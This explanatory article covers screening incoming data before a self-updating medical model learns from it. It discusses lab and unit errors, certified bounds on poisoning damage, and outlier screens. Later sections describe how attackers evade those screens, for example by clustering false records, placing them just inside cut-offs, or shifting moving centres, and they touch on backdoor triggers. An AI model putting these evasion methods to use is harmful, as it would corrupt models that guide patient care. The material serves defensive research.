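# Screening input data before a learning medical system updates itself

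## How a medical model learns in use, and how bad data get in

A medical model is software that takes in data about a patient, such as blood results, a scan or a heart monitor trace, and returns a result that a clinician or device can act on, such as a diagnosis, risk score or dose. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a training program has fitted to past records. Most medical models keep the parameters they shipped with, but a learning medical system keeps changing its parameters based on the data it receives in use. This lets it adjust to a new scanner or to the patients of a particular hospital. However, a wrong record can also change the model and so affect other patients' care. Screening means catching such records, or the changes they would cause, before the model updates.

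### Locked models and learning systems

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A locked algorithm does not change with use, so it gives the same result each time it gets the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan can get different readings in January and June. The two are ends of a spectrum, and the products that FDA had cleared by 2019 were typically locked. A locked model can improve only when its maker trains and releases a new version.

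The argument for letting a medical model learn in use is that hospital data keep changing. *Continual learning in medical image analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons: differences in scanner manufacturer, staining and imaging protocols, slice thickness and patients. Accuracy falls when the images drift away from those in the training set. Retraining from scratch requires the old data as well as the new, and privacy rules may have made the old data unavailable. Continual learning avoids retraining from scratch, but a neural network that fits itself to new data can lose much of its accuracy on the old, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Even clean data can cause it, which is one reason to test the updated model as well as the incoming records.

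In batch updating, a system collects records for a day or a quarter, then computes one update from all of them. In continuous updating, each record can change the parameters as it arrives. FDA splits adaptation into two stages: learning, in which the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, in which the new version goes live. Screening has to finish before the new version is live. A batch system may leave weeks for this, while a continuous system may leave almost no time unless its designers deliberately hold records back. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, favours batches for a different reason, listing them among the ways to reduce unwanted access to a device.

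### One record on its way to the update

Take a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear. A rising level suggests that the kidneys are failing.

Errors can occur before the analyser runs. The tube may hold another patient's blood, or a nurse may have drawn the blood from an arm with a drip in it. Laboratories look for these errors with a delta check, which compares a result with the same patient's previous one. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed the idea in 1974 as a way to find misidentified specimens. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, a set of Croatian laboratory guidelines, reports that mix-ups and dilution by intravenous fluid are still the most common pre-analysis errors that delta checks find.

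The analyser can also be slightly wrong all the time. *Creatinine standardization* compared several methods against a reference method at a decision level of 1.2 mg/dL. Every method caught all the raised results, but calibration differed so much that specificity, the share of normal results correctly called normal, ranged from 62.7% to 94.9%. A single correction factor raised the worst method's specificity to 100%. Each reading from that analyser could look plausible, but a learning system attached to it would still learn the bias.

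When software stores a result, the problems are mostly with units. Kumar, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, pooled the records of 1.86 million people with chronic kidney disease from five databases. They report up to six different units for creatinine but list eight, including "microU/L" and "mmol" with no volume. In *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, German university hospitals wrote mg/dL in at least three ways. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* found units such as "??", "77" and "NULL". Numbers can also be placeholders. The records behind *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* used 0 for unavailable results, so a model could learn from those zeros as if they were real measurements.

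*Electronic health record data quality variability across a multistate clinical research network* applied the same data quality rules at every site in one network. For height, weight and blood pressure, the worst site had 2.4% of values missing or out of range. For laboratory values and units, the rules flagged more than 10% of patients at every site, and 99.4% at one. The causes were units that differed from those the rules expected and units that sites had left blank. A screen that quarantined every flagged patient's record would have kept nearly all of that last site's patients out of the model's updates.

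Data managers often infer missing units. Kumar and colleagues, for example, assigned g/dL to haemoglobin values that had no unit and ran from 3 to 22. This is sensible when the ranges for different units lie far apart, which is not always the case. *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, which cleaned the clinical data of a British COVID-19 database, treated creatinine values below 0.5 as mmol/L and converted them. Values from 0.5 to 20 could have been in mg/dL or could have been mistakes, so the pipeline discarded them. Urea was harder to resolve because its normal range is about 2–7 in mmol/L and 6–20 in mg/dL. A value of 6.5 could be in either unit, and the team could not tell which hospitals used which.

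*24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that got past several checks in a row at a hospital in Suining, China. The patient was 38 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, and her doctor wanted to know how much protein she was losing in her urine each day. The analyser worked in mg/dL and the hospital reported in g/L, so the laboratory's software multiplied each result by 0.01. Her sample held more protein than the analyser could measure, so the analyser added an alarm code, the letter F, to the result. The software received "456.56F", could not read it as a number and skipped the multiplication. Staff deleted the F, and the report gave 456.56 g/L, equivalent to more than half a kilogram of protein in one day.

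The doctor did not believe the result and called the laboratory. The laboratory reran the sample on the same settings, got 460.60 g/L, and took the 0.88% difference as confirmation. The quality supervisor heard about it only a week later. At a stronger dilution, the sample measured 5.30 g/L. The missing conversion had made the first value 100 times too high, and the overloaded analyser had made it about 14% too low. If the conversion had run, the record would have shown 4.57 g/L, which would have looked ordinary for a patient this ill. Any learning system connected to that database would have received 456.56 g/L with its one warning removed. Pooling data from several hospitals can also lose such warnings. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data* found that sites marked invalid measurements with different codes, some of them known only in-house.

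Most medical models also need a label, the answer that the model should learn to give for that record. In use, labels come from diagnosis codes, from clinicians who confirm or correct the model's output, or from what later happens to the patient. Even a true label can mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Japan, where a hospital may admit a patient to test for kidney disease, so a "kidney disease admission" there may not mean what it means in Britain. IMDRF points out that routine records also reflect what patients could afford and what they preferred. Once clinicians follow a model's advice, that advice also affects the labels, creating a feedback loop.

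The system then screens the data, if it has a screen, and updates itself. The hospital can later correct a wrong value in its database, but this does not undo the value's effect on the model's parameters. In federated learning, hospitals send parameter updates instead of patient records, so the central server can screen only the updates.

### Four causes, one number

Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 1.0 to 2.0 mg/dL overnight. The blood sample may have come from someone else, in which case the record is corrupted. The value may be right but the label wrong, because a clerk picked the code for healthy kidneys, and the model then learns that 2.0 is healthy. Someone with access to the system may have entered 2.0 to shift the model, which is poisoning. Or the patient's kidneys may be failing, in which case the record is correct, urgent, and probably more useful for training the model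 than a hundred ordinary ones.

The number is 2.0 in every case, so no rule based on the number alone can tell these cases apart. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, an earlier set of Croatian recommendations, attributes a jump beyond the limits to either a significant change in the patient's condition or a problem with the sample, and leaves the laboratory to find out which. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as a second sample, the patient's chart, the access log or the other results from that morning. If every patient at one site shifted on the same day, a new analyser or a changed file format is a more likely cause than an outbreak of kidney failure. Deliberate manipulation is harder to detect because the attacker can choose values that fit the innocent explanations. IMDRF warns that people may mistake poisoning for natural performance drift or for errors within the model's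 specification.

Poisoning takes several forms, which affect the model differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) revises a taxonomy of them from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. General poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall, so a held-out test set (labelled data never used in training) has a fair chance of revealing the damage. Targeted poisoning changes the output for chosen cases, such as one patient or one rare diagnosis, and barely changes average accuracy. A backdoor is a learned flaw that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an X-ray, so a test set without the trigger will not reveal it. NIST also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers directly with the model's parameters or updates and needs no false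 record.

### What learning does to a single error

The simplest possible learning system has one parameter. Let θ be its estimate of the usual creatinine in some group of patients, z the newest value, and η the learning rate, which is the weight that the newest value gets:

θ_new = (1 − η)θ + ηz

In this example, η = 0.01, the true creatinine level is 1.0 mg/dL, and θ is already correct. A value arrives in µmol/L, but the software reads it as mg/dL. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the creatinine conversion as 1 mmol/L = 11.312 mg/dL, so a true level of 1.0 mg/dL arrives as 88.4. (The factor for glucose is 18, so the conversion depends on the substance.) The new estimate is 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 88.4 = 1.874.

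A locked model given the same record would get it wrong but handle the next patient exactly as before. The learning system carries the error forward. Right after the mistake, a patient whose creatinine has really risen to 1.8 mg/dL looks slightly better than average. Each clean value of 1.0 then removes 1% of the remaining error, so after n clean updates the error is 0.874 × 0.99ⁿ. The error takes about 69 updates to halve, and the estimate stays above 1.2 mg/dL, the decision level in the calibration study, until the 147th.

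A smaller learning rate reduces the initial jump, but the error takes longer to fade. With η = 0.001 the jump is only 0.087, but the half-life is 693 updates. The excess summed over all later estimates is 87.4 at either rate, equal to the original error. The smaller rate also slows learning from correct data. If a lasting change in the patients moves the real level to 1.2, the system needs 693 updates to get halfway there, compared with 69 at the larger rate.

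An attacker would send plausible values, such as 1.3, rather than 88.4. A run of 69 values of 1.3 would move the estimate from 1.0 to 1.15. Genuine records arriving in between would pull it back, so the outcome depends on the contamination rate ε, the share of incoming records that are bad.

With batching, the plain average of 99 values of 1.0 and one of 88.4 is still 1.874, but a person or program can see the 88.4 next to the other values before any of them affects the model.

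Real medical models have thousands or billions of parameters, and the effect of one bad record may not fade in this orderly way. Later training may erase it, or it may persist but change the model's output for only a few patients.

### What a screen can decide, and what mistakes cost

A screen can accept a record, reject it, or quarantine it, which keeps it out of the update until a person or a further check decides whether to use it. If bad data have already entered an update, rollback returns the model to its parameters from before that update. These decisions concern only learning. The clinician should still see a quarantined creatinine of 2.0 quickly, because it may be real.

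Accepting a bad record causes the harm described in the last few paragraphs. Rejecting a good one means the model learns nothing from it, which is trivial once but serious if the rejected records keep coming from the same sort of patient. Quarantine takes staff time and leaves the model out of date while records wait. Rollback is the least selective option. It discards the good updates along with the bad one, unless the hospital kept the records and can replay them, and it does nothing for patients whom the faulty version has already advised. Someone must also know when the bad data came in. IMDRF therefore wants manufacturers to keep model versions and track where each piece of data came from. Kumar and colleagues similarly stored every laboratory value both raw and converted, so that anyone could undo a wrong conversion.

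The harder constraint is that when bad records are rare, even a good screen raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100,000 records come in and 100 of them are bad, so ε is 0.1%. A screen that catches 95% of the bad records and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones will catch 95 bad records, miss 5, and flag 1,998 clean ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about one in 22, will be right. At three minutes an alarm, a reviewer would spend about 105 hours finding those 95 bad records, and by the second week would be dismissing alarms by habit, much as the staff in Suining dismissed the F.

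Doctors know this problem from screening people for rare diseases. *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, of screening for an inherited muscle-wasting disease. It was 100% in 15 studies but 4% in one and 17% in another, because when a disease is this rare, a handful of false positives can outnumber the true cases. Those programmes partly addressed this by running a second and sometimes a third test on the same blood spot before anyone called the family back. Quarantine can work the same way, provided that the second check uses different information from the first. Rerunning the same sample on the same settings, as in Suining, adds almost no information.

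The example's 2% false-alarm rate may be too low. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, set their limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ordinary differences between a patient's consecutive results, so about one ordinary pair in ten falls outside them. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the screen in the example would raise 10,085 alarms, of which fewer than 1% would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the screen could flag no more than about one clean record in a thousand.

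A hospital might skip the review and reject every flagged record. It would then lose 1,998 of 99,900 clean records. A random loss of that size would be harmless, but the screen flags records that look unusual compared with the reference data, the trusted past records. Records from patients with rare diseases look unusual even when they are correct, as do those from very ill patients and from groups that the reference data barely cover. The woman in Suining really was losing over 6 g of protein a day, more than 40 times the upper limit of normal. A screen strict enough to stop anything that far above normal would have rejected her correct result along with the false one.

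An average false-alarm rate can hide this. Suppose 1,000 of the clean records come from patients with an uncommon condition and the screen flags 400 of them. If it flags 1.6% of everyone else, the overall false-alarm rate is still 2%. The model then learns about the uncommon condition from the 600 patients who most resemble people without it. If the records that passed become the next reference data, these patients will be even scarcer in it, and the screen will score the next such patient's record as more unusual. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured separately for each group of patients, and for a rare condition there may be too few records to measure it well.

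## What mathematics says a screen can guarantee

The alarm counts above are based on the assumption that nobody designs bad records to evade the screen. An attacker who knows the cut-off can place every false record just inside it, and a screen that stops ten known attacks may fail against an eleventh. To get a mathematical guarantee, researchers specify what the attacker can do, then prove an upper bound on the damage from any attack within those limits. They call this bound a certificate, and it holds only if its assumptions are true.

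### The contamination model

Most of the proofs share one picture of the data. With probability ε an incoming record z is false and the attacker picks its values. Otherwise it is honest and comes from the ordinary distribution of patients, P:

z ~ ε · (attacker's choice) + (1 − ε) · P

The attacker can add records but cannot change or delete honest ones. The same model covers accidental faults, treating them as records added without a plan. An upper bound on the harm from the worst attack therefore also applies to any faults that are no more frequent than the attacker's records and pass the same screen.

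A static attacker prepares all the false records before training begins, while an adaptive attacker watches the model as it learns and picks each false record accordingly. A learning medical system is more exposed to adaptive attackers because the results it gives out between updates reveal something about its parameters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker by the number of batches they can poison and how far they can alter each one. This description may suit a hospital that updates its model once a quarter better than a constant ε.

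### A screen with a fixed centre

The one-parameter learner from before updates by θ_new = (1 − η)θ + ηz. We measure everything in standard deviations of the honest values and set their true average to 0. The screen admits only values within r of a fixed centre, correctly set to 0 using trusted past data.

In the long run, the average of θ equals the average of the values that the screen admits. Honest values average 0 and a false value can be r at most, so the displacement is at most

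ε · r + (1 − ε) · 0 = εr

With ε = 0.05 and r = 3, the displacement is 0.15 standard deviations. If creatinine in the group averages 1.0 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 0.2 mg/dL, the attacker can shift the estimate by 0.03 mg/dL. (For normally distributed data, the screen also rejects 0.27% of honest values, which raises the displacement from 0.15 to 0.1504 standard deviations.) The learning rate η doesn't affect the size of the displacement, but a slower learner takes longer to reach it.

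### A bound against an attacker who watches

An attacker who sees θ after every record can do no better than this, and a theorem in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) helps to show why. The paper treats learning as a Markov process, meaning that the next parameters depend only on the current ones and the newest record. The attacker then faces a Markov decision problem, which is to choose the action in each state that brings the largest average reward over time. The state is θ, the action is a false record that the screen allows, and the reward is the model's loss, ℓ(θ).

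Finding the attacker's best strategy exactly would mean solving a linear program with infinitely many unknowns. Theorem 1 uses duality to put a ceiling on the answer without solving it. Choose any function λ of the parameters. Then, for every strategy,

long-run average loss ≤ max over θ and z of { E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ) }

Here z is the attacker's record, θ′ is the parameters after the next update, and E averages over whether the next record is honest or false. Over a long run, the expected changes in λ cancel, so adding them to the loss leaves the average loss unchanged. An average cannot exceed the largest single value, so the largest value of the loss plus the expected change in λ is a ceiling on the average loss. A badly chosen λ still gives a valid ceiling, but one too high to be useful.

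For the running mean, let the loss be the displacement, ℓ(θ) = θ, and choose λ(θ) = θ/η. The expected change in λ is −θ + εz. Adding the loss cancels θ and leaves εz, which never exceeds εr. An attacker who sends r every time, without observing the model, reaches this maximum, so observing the model gives an attacker no advantage here.

Bose and colleagues work out the bound for mean estimation and for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. In the 20-dimensional mean-estimation test, their defence added random noise to each update. They tuned the noise on 10 simulated normal distributions, tried it on 50 others, and report much lower error under attack than with no defence. This result is odd because independent noise adds to the squared error of a linear update, so an attacker who sent the same records as they would without the defence would do at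 least as much damage. The theorem does not depend on this result, but the result is not a good reason for a designer to add noise.

The classifier tests used three public image collections, with each image reduced to 30 numbers and between 1% and 5% of the records false. Bose and colleagues chose the learning rate and the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, on some pairs of classes and then tested on another. For handwritten digits, they tuned on pairs such as 4 against 9 and tested on 1 against 7. They tried two attacks that followed the model's gradient and one that flipped labels. The loss always stayed below the certificate, as it must if the certificate is a valid upper bound. It is still unclear how much of the gap between them comes from a loose bound and how much from weak attacks.

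They also tested a linear model that scores the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and found that poorly chosen settings left it vulnerable. This suggests that the certificate could be used to compare learning rates before release, though none of the data were medical.

### When the screen follows the model

A screen with a fixed centre rejects correct records when the true average changes. If the average rises by 3 standard deviations, the screen rejects half of the correct records and the estimate stops at 2.2. Re-centring the screen on the model's own estimate, so that it admits anything within r of the current θ, lets it follow real change, but the attacker can then send θ + r every time, and the limit moves with the estimate.

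Suppose first that every honest record still passes. False records push θ up by ηεr per record on average, and honest ones pull it back by η(1 − ε)θ. The two balance at

θ = εr / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.05 and r = 3 this gives 0.158, barely worse than 0.150. But as the centre moves up, the screen starts to reject honest records on the low side, and those are the ones that pull hardest. For normal data and r = 3, the average pull of the honest records that still pass is

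G(θ) = θ[Φ(θ + 3) − Φ(θ − 3)] − φ(θ − 3) + φ(θ + 3)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left. G grows at first, because the honest records lie farther from the centre, and then shrinks, because fewer of them get through. Its peak is 1.448, at θ = 2.12. The false records push with a force of 3ε against (1 − ε)G, so once 3ε exceeds 1.448(1 − ε) there is no point at which the honest records can hold the estimate. That happens at ε = 0.325, roughly one third.

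| False records (ε) | Fixed centre, εr | Moving centre, εr/(1 − ε) | Moving centre, honest rejections counted | Honest records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.53 | 7% |
| 32% | 0.96 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 12% |
| 33% | 0.99 | 1.48 | no limit | approaches 100% |

Displacements are in standard deviations, and the fourth column comes from solving the balance numerically. That solution ignores chance variation, which can push the estimate past the balance point at a somewhat lower ε. With η = 0.01 and ε = 33%, the estimate moves slowly past 2.1 over about 2,000 records. Once the screen is rejecting nearly all the honest patients, the estimate moves about one standard deviation every hundred records.

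An attacker who controls far less than one third of all records can still control one third of the records in a small group. Suppose 95 of 100 records are honest, 10 of those come from patients with an uncommon condition, and the attacker assigns all 5 false records to that condition. Then ε is 5% overall but 5 out of 15, or one third, within the group. A model that keeps a separate estimate and moving screen for those patients has already reached the tipping point.

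Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, had derived the εr/(1 − ε) limit for software that protects web servers. The software keeps a running average of normal traffic, flags anything farther than r from it and learns from the rest. They first assumed that the attacker controls all the traffic, and found that the result then depends heavily on how much past data the detector keeps. If it starts with n records and averages everything it has ever seen, i false records move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it three radii takes about 19n false records. If it keeps a fixed window of n records, the displacement is i/n radii, and 3n false records are enough. The learner with η = 0.01 behaves like a detector with a window of 100 records. Long memory protects the centre but, like a small learning rate, slows the response to real change.

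If the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov prove this on the assumption, which they themselves call artificial, that the detector accepts every honest record. They then drop it and add a safeguard: if the false-alarm rate passes a limit α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a time. The ceiling becomes

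(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is 0.063 radii, or 0.19 standard deviations at r = 3. The proof still assumes that all honest records start out within r of the centre, which is not quite true of normally distributed data. Even so, the safeguard would work in the example above, where the screen reaches a 1% false-alarm rate when the estimate is off by about 0.67 standard deviations. A hospital that stopped learning at that point would prevent the runaway at any ε. However, it would need the review time estimated earlier to determine which flagged records were honest. If it counted every flag instead, an attacker could halt learning by sending junk.

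### Records with many values

An attacker can push a single measurement only up or down, but can push a record with hundreds of values in many more directions. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage from such records in the static case, for an attacker who knows the clean data and the screen. The defender deletes outliers and then trains a classifier on the rest. The paper considers two screens. The sphere drops records too far from the average of their class, and the slab does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages.

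The bound replaces the worst loss on new cases, which nobody can compute, with a quantity that an algorithm can compute. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for the loss on new cases to be close to the loss on the clean training records. Because loss is never negative, the loss on the clean records cannot exceed the loss on clean and false records together. The bound also assumes that deleting outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model. The problem then becomes a game in which the attacker picks the worst records that the screen admits and the defender picks the parameters that minimise the total loss. The algorithm repeatedly finds the admissible record on which the current model has the highest loss and adjusts the model to it. This gives an upper limit on the loss, and the records collected along the way form a real attack whose damage often comes close to that limit.

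Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the screen the true class averages, which no real defender has. They measured contamination as the number of false records per 100 clean ones. On two image tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and telling dogs from fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4% even at 30% contamination, and the certified upper limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, only 3% contamination raised the error from 12% to 23%. Each review had 89,527 possible words as inputs, most of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to write harmful reviews that passed the screen. A patient record with thousands of mostly blank diagnosis codes probably resembles the reviews more than the digits.

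They then made the screen estimate the class averages from the poisoned data, as a real one would have to. With up to 5% poisoning, the image tasks stayed safe. At 30%, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. As with the moving centre, but in many dimensions, the false records had shifted a class average and rotated the slab, so the screen admitted points far outside its original limits.

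The screens that gave safe results also discard many honest records. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate them with cut-offs at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each screen discards about 30% of honest records. This loss hardly matters for recognising digits, but in a hospital the discarded records would include those of many of the sickest patients. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage, because it needs clean data, which nobody has once the system is running.

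### The same data with two explanations

Suppose 5% of the creatinine values in a group now lie 3 standard deviations above the old average. At one hospital, an attacker entered those values. At another, they come from patients with failing kidneys, sent by a new clinic. The two streams have the same distribution so, as with the single creatinine of 2.0, no rule based on the values alone can distinguish them. The true average is 0 standard deviations above the old one at the first hospital and 0.15 at the second. Any estimate will be wrong by at least 0.075 at one of them, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.075, half of the fixed screen's 0.15.

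Stronger assumptions narrow this gap but do not close it. Even if the designer knows that honest values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can make a group that averages 0 and a group that averages 0.13 produce identical streams.

A tighter guarantee therefore needs trusted data from outside the stream. If a second laboratory remeasures 178 randomly chosen patients, the standard error of their average is 0.075, so a displacement of 0.15 is noticeable at two standard errors. The sample has to be recent, because old reference data describe patients before the change, when they looked the same at both hospitals. Trusted labels, such as records of which patients later needed dialysis, can also help as long as the attacker cannot write those too.

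*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) cautions that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough of it could train on it alone. An attacker who slips false records into the trusted set also defeats any defence that relies on it. Trusted records are useful to a medical system when there are enough to check an average but too few to train the model.

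### Where the theorems stop

Every bound above needs a value for ε, and no hospital knows its own. Bose and colleagues also assume that each record has the same chance of being false, whereas a broken analyser can make every value wrong for a morning and none for the rest of the month. If the fixed screen with η = 0.01 and r = 3 receives 69 false records in a row once in every 1,380 records, the overall rate is 5% and the long-run average displacement is still 0.15, but the estimate is off by 1.5 standard deviations at the end of each burst. In the creatinine example, this puts the estimate at 1.3 mg/dL, above the decision level of 1.2, so a bound on the average does not protect patients seen just after a burst.

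An average over patients can hide harm too. Bose and colleagues' framework lets a designer measure the loss on a chosen group, but the designer has to name the group in advance, and their experiments used the general population. Certifying the result for one particular patient is hard even for simple models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only change labels and wants to flip the answer for one chosen case. They prove that finding a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They compute upper and lower limits instead.

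Most modern models that read scans or clinical notes are deep networks, which neither main result covers. The upper bound from Steinhardt and colleagues requires a convex loss, which has a single valley, so training always ends at the bottom. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and an attacker might steer training into a bad one. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

More recent research goes somewhat beyond linear models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) aims to certify a given model and its training procedure against an attacker who knows the architecture, starting parameters, data and settings. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) bounds the chance that false user preferences change the final version of a language model during one kind of post-training. With the other settings fixed, the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square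 root of the number of users, so it shrinks as a share of users. If 10,000 users required 100 false preferences (1%), a million would require 1,000 (0.1%).

The assumption about honest data can fail with no attacker present. Suppose the creatinine screen admits values from 0.4 to 1.6 mg/dL, and 2% of the honest patients are on dialysis with values around 8, but the trusted data contained none of them. The true average is 1.14, but the screen rejects every dialysis patient, so the model still learns an average of 1.0. That error of 0.14 is nearly five times the certificate's limit of 0.03 on the error an attacker can cause.

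## Experiments on outlier screening and how it is evaded

A range check, such as one on creatinine, examines one measurement at a time. Screens for whole records usually score each record by how unusual it is, then quarantine or delete those with the highest scores. Researchers test such a screen by adding false records to a dataset, running the screen, training a model on the remaining records and measuring the damage to the model. These experiments can include deep networks, which the main proofs do not cover, but the results apply only to the attacks tested.

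### Six scores

In the formulas below, x is a record written as a list of numbers, y is its label, and μ_y is the average of all records with that label.

| Score | Formula | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | The record is far from the average for its label |
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(x − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_y)] | It is far from the average, given how the values usually vary together |
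| Slab | absolute value of (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ(x − μ_y) | It is far from the average along the line joining the two class centres |
| Training loss | ℓ(θ; x, y) | A model trained on all the data fits its label badly |
| Distance from a low-rank subspace (SVD) | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ | It does not follow the main patterns in the data |
| k nearest neighbours | distance from x to its k-th nearest record | Few other records resemble it |

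Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together. Suppose creatinine and urea each have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling and a correlation of 0.8, because failing kidneys raise both. One patient has both values 2 above average, while another has creatinine 2 above and urea 2 below. Both records are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.11 and 6.32, so only the second record looks unusual.

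The training loss is most useful for finding wrong labels. With cross-entropy loss, a record scores 0.1 if the model assigns its label a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if the model assigns it 1%. A correct but rare diagnosis can also score 4.6.

The SVD score uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which records vary most. For example, forty blood values might mostly follow a few patterns, such as dehydration or inflammation. The matrix V holds these main directions, and the score is the size of the part of a record that they don't explain.

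### How false records hide one another

All six scores compare a record with other records, some of which may also be false. Suppose an attacker adds one false record far from every real patient. With k = 5, the record's fifth-nearest neighbour is a distant real patient, so it gets a high score. If the attacker adds six copies instead, each has five neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score.

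Deleting exact duplicates helps little, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly. Deleting near-duplicates would also remove genuine records, because a hospital patient who has a blood test every morning produces many that are almost identical. A better rule might be to count only neighbours from other patients, which would force the attacker to falsify several patients' records.

An attacker can move the centre of a screen that is re-centred on its own data, as the last section showed, and can also widen the screen if its covariance matrix is re-estimated from that data. If a share ε of the records are false and identical, their Mahalanobis distance cannot exceed √[(1 − ε)/ε], however far they are from the real patients. With a cut-off of 3, false records that make up 3% of the data can lie up to 3.6 true standard deviations from the real patients' average and still pass. At 5%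 the limit is 4.2, and at 10% there is no limit.

The SVD and loss scores fail for similar reasons. Enough false records clustered together form a pattern of their own, which V may then include. Training also tends to fit these records, because one adjustment to the model lowers the loss on all of them at once.

### The 2018 test

Before 2018, researchers mostly tested screens against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and the screens did well. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five screens, one for each score in the table except the Mahalanobis distance, against attacks designed to evade all of them. The attacks targeted a linear classifier. The attacker could add up to 3 false records for every 100 clean ones, and each screen then removed the 5% of records in each class with the highest scores. In principle,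 that was enough to remove every false record and some clean ones.

The attack raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection, where the model sorts spam from ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, against whichever of the five screens limited the damage most. The false data equalled 3% of the real data, which for Enron is about 124 false emails added to 4,137 real ones.

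Clustering got the attack past the nearest-neighbour and SVD screens. It does not defeat the class-centre distance and slab screens, because false records making up 3% of the data can hardly move a class average. To evade those screens, Koh and colleagues treated the screen's rule as a constraint and searched for the most harmful records that satisfied it. Since the averages barely move, an attacker can work out the rule from clean data before adding any false records. The two methods combine well. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the linear models they used and a screen with fixed convex limits, putting all the false records at just two points, one in each class, can do as much harm as any other arrangement.

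Evading the loss screen took a further step, because the screen's scores depend on the trained model. The attacker first chose a set of bad parameters, then looked for records that would pull the model towards those parameters and have a low loss under them. An older attack without this step reached only 10% error on Enron, because the loss screen caught many of its records.

The attacks required little computation. One of the three raised the Enron error to 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while the slowest took 286 minutes with a graphics card. The results depended more on the dataset than on the attack method. Error rose from 1% to 8% on a task with pictures of dogs and fish but barely changed on telling the digit 1 from 7, which is consistent with the certified bounds for both tasks.

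The nearest-neighbour and SVD screens did not weaken the attacks, but without the screen on distance to the class centre, the attacker could have sent records as extreme as they liked. The loss screen worked much better when the defender trained in a way the attacker did not expect, using either another loss function or a single pass through the data. A continuous learner also makes a single pass, so a hospital might benefit from keeping its training settings private. Stronger regularisation generally hurt the defender under the distance screen, because the model became less able to fit both the false and the honest records.

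A single successful attack like this disproves the claim that a screen stops all poisoning at that contamination rate, whereas a hundred failed attacks would not prove it. The result does not show how often anyone would try such an attack. The attacker in these tests also had the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, which few people outside a hospital's own data team could obtain. The records were emails, reviews and pictures, so the tests do not measure what a hospital would lose by removing 5% of every class. When an attack evades the screen, nearly all the removed records are honest ones.

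### Screens that use the model's own features

A backdoor trigger may change only a few pixels out of a million, which hardly affects an image's distance to the class centre. But the trigger must strongly affect some of the internal values of a network that has learned the backdoor, so two well-known screens score those values instead of the pixels.

One is *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender trains a network on all the data, takes each record's representation (the list of values at one of the network's inner layers) and, class by class, finds the direction v along which the representations vary most. The score is

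s = absolute value of (h − h̄)ᵀv

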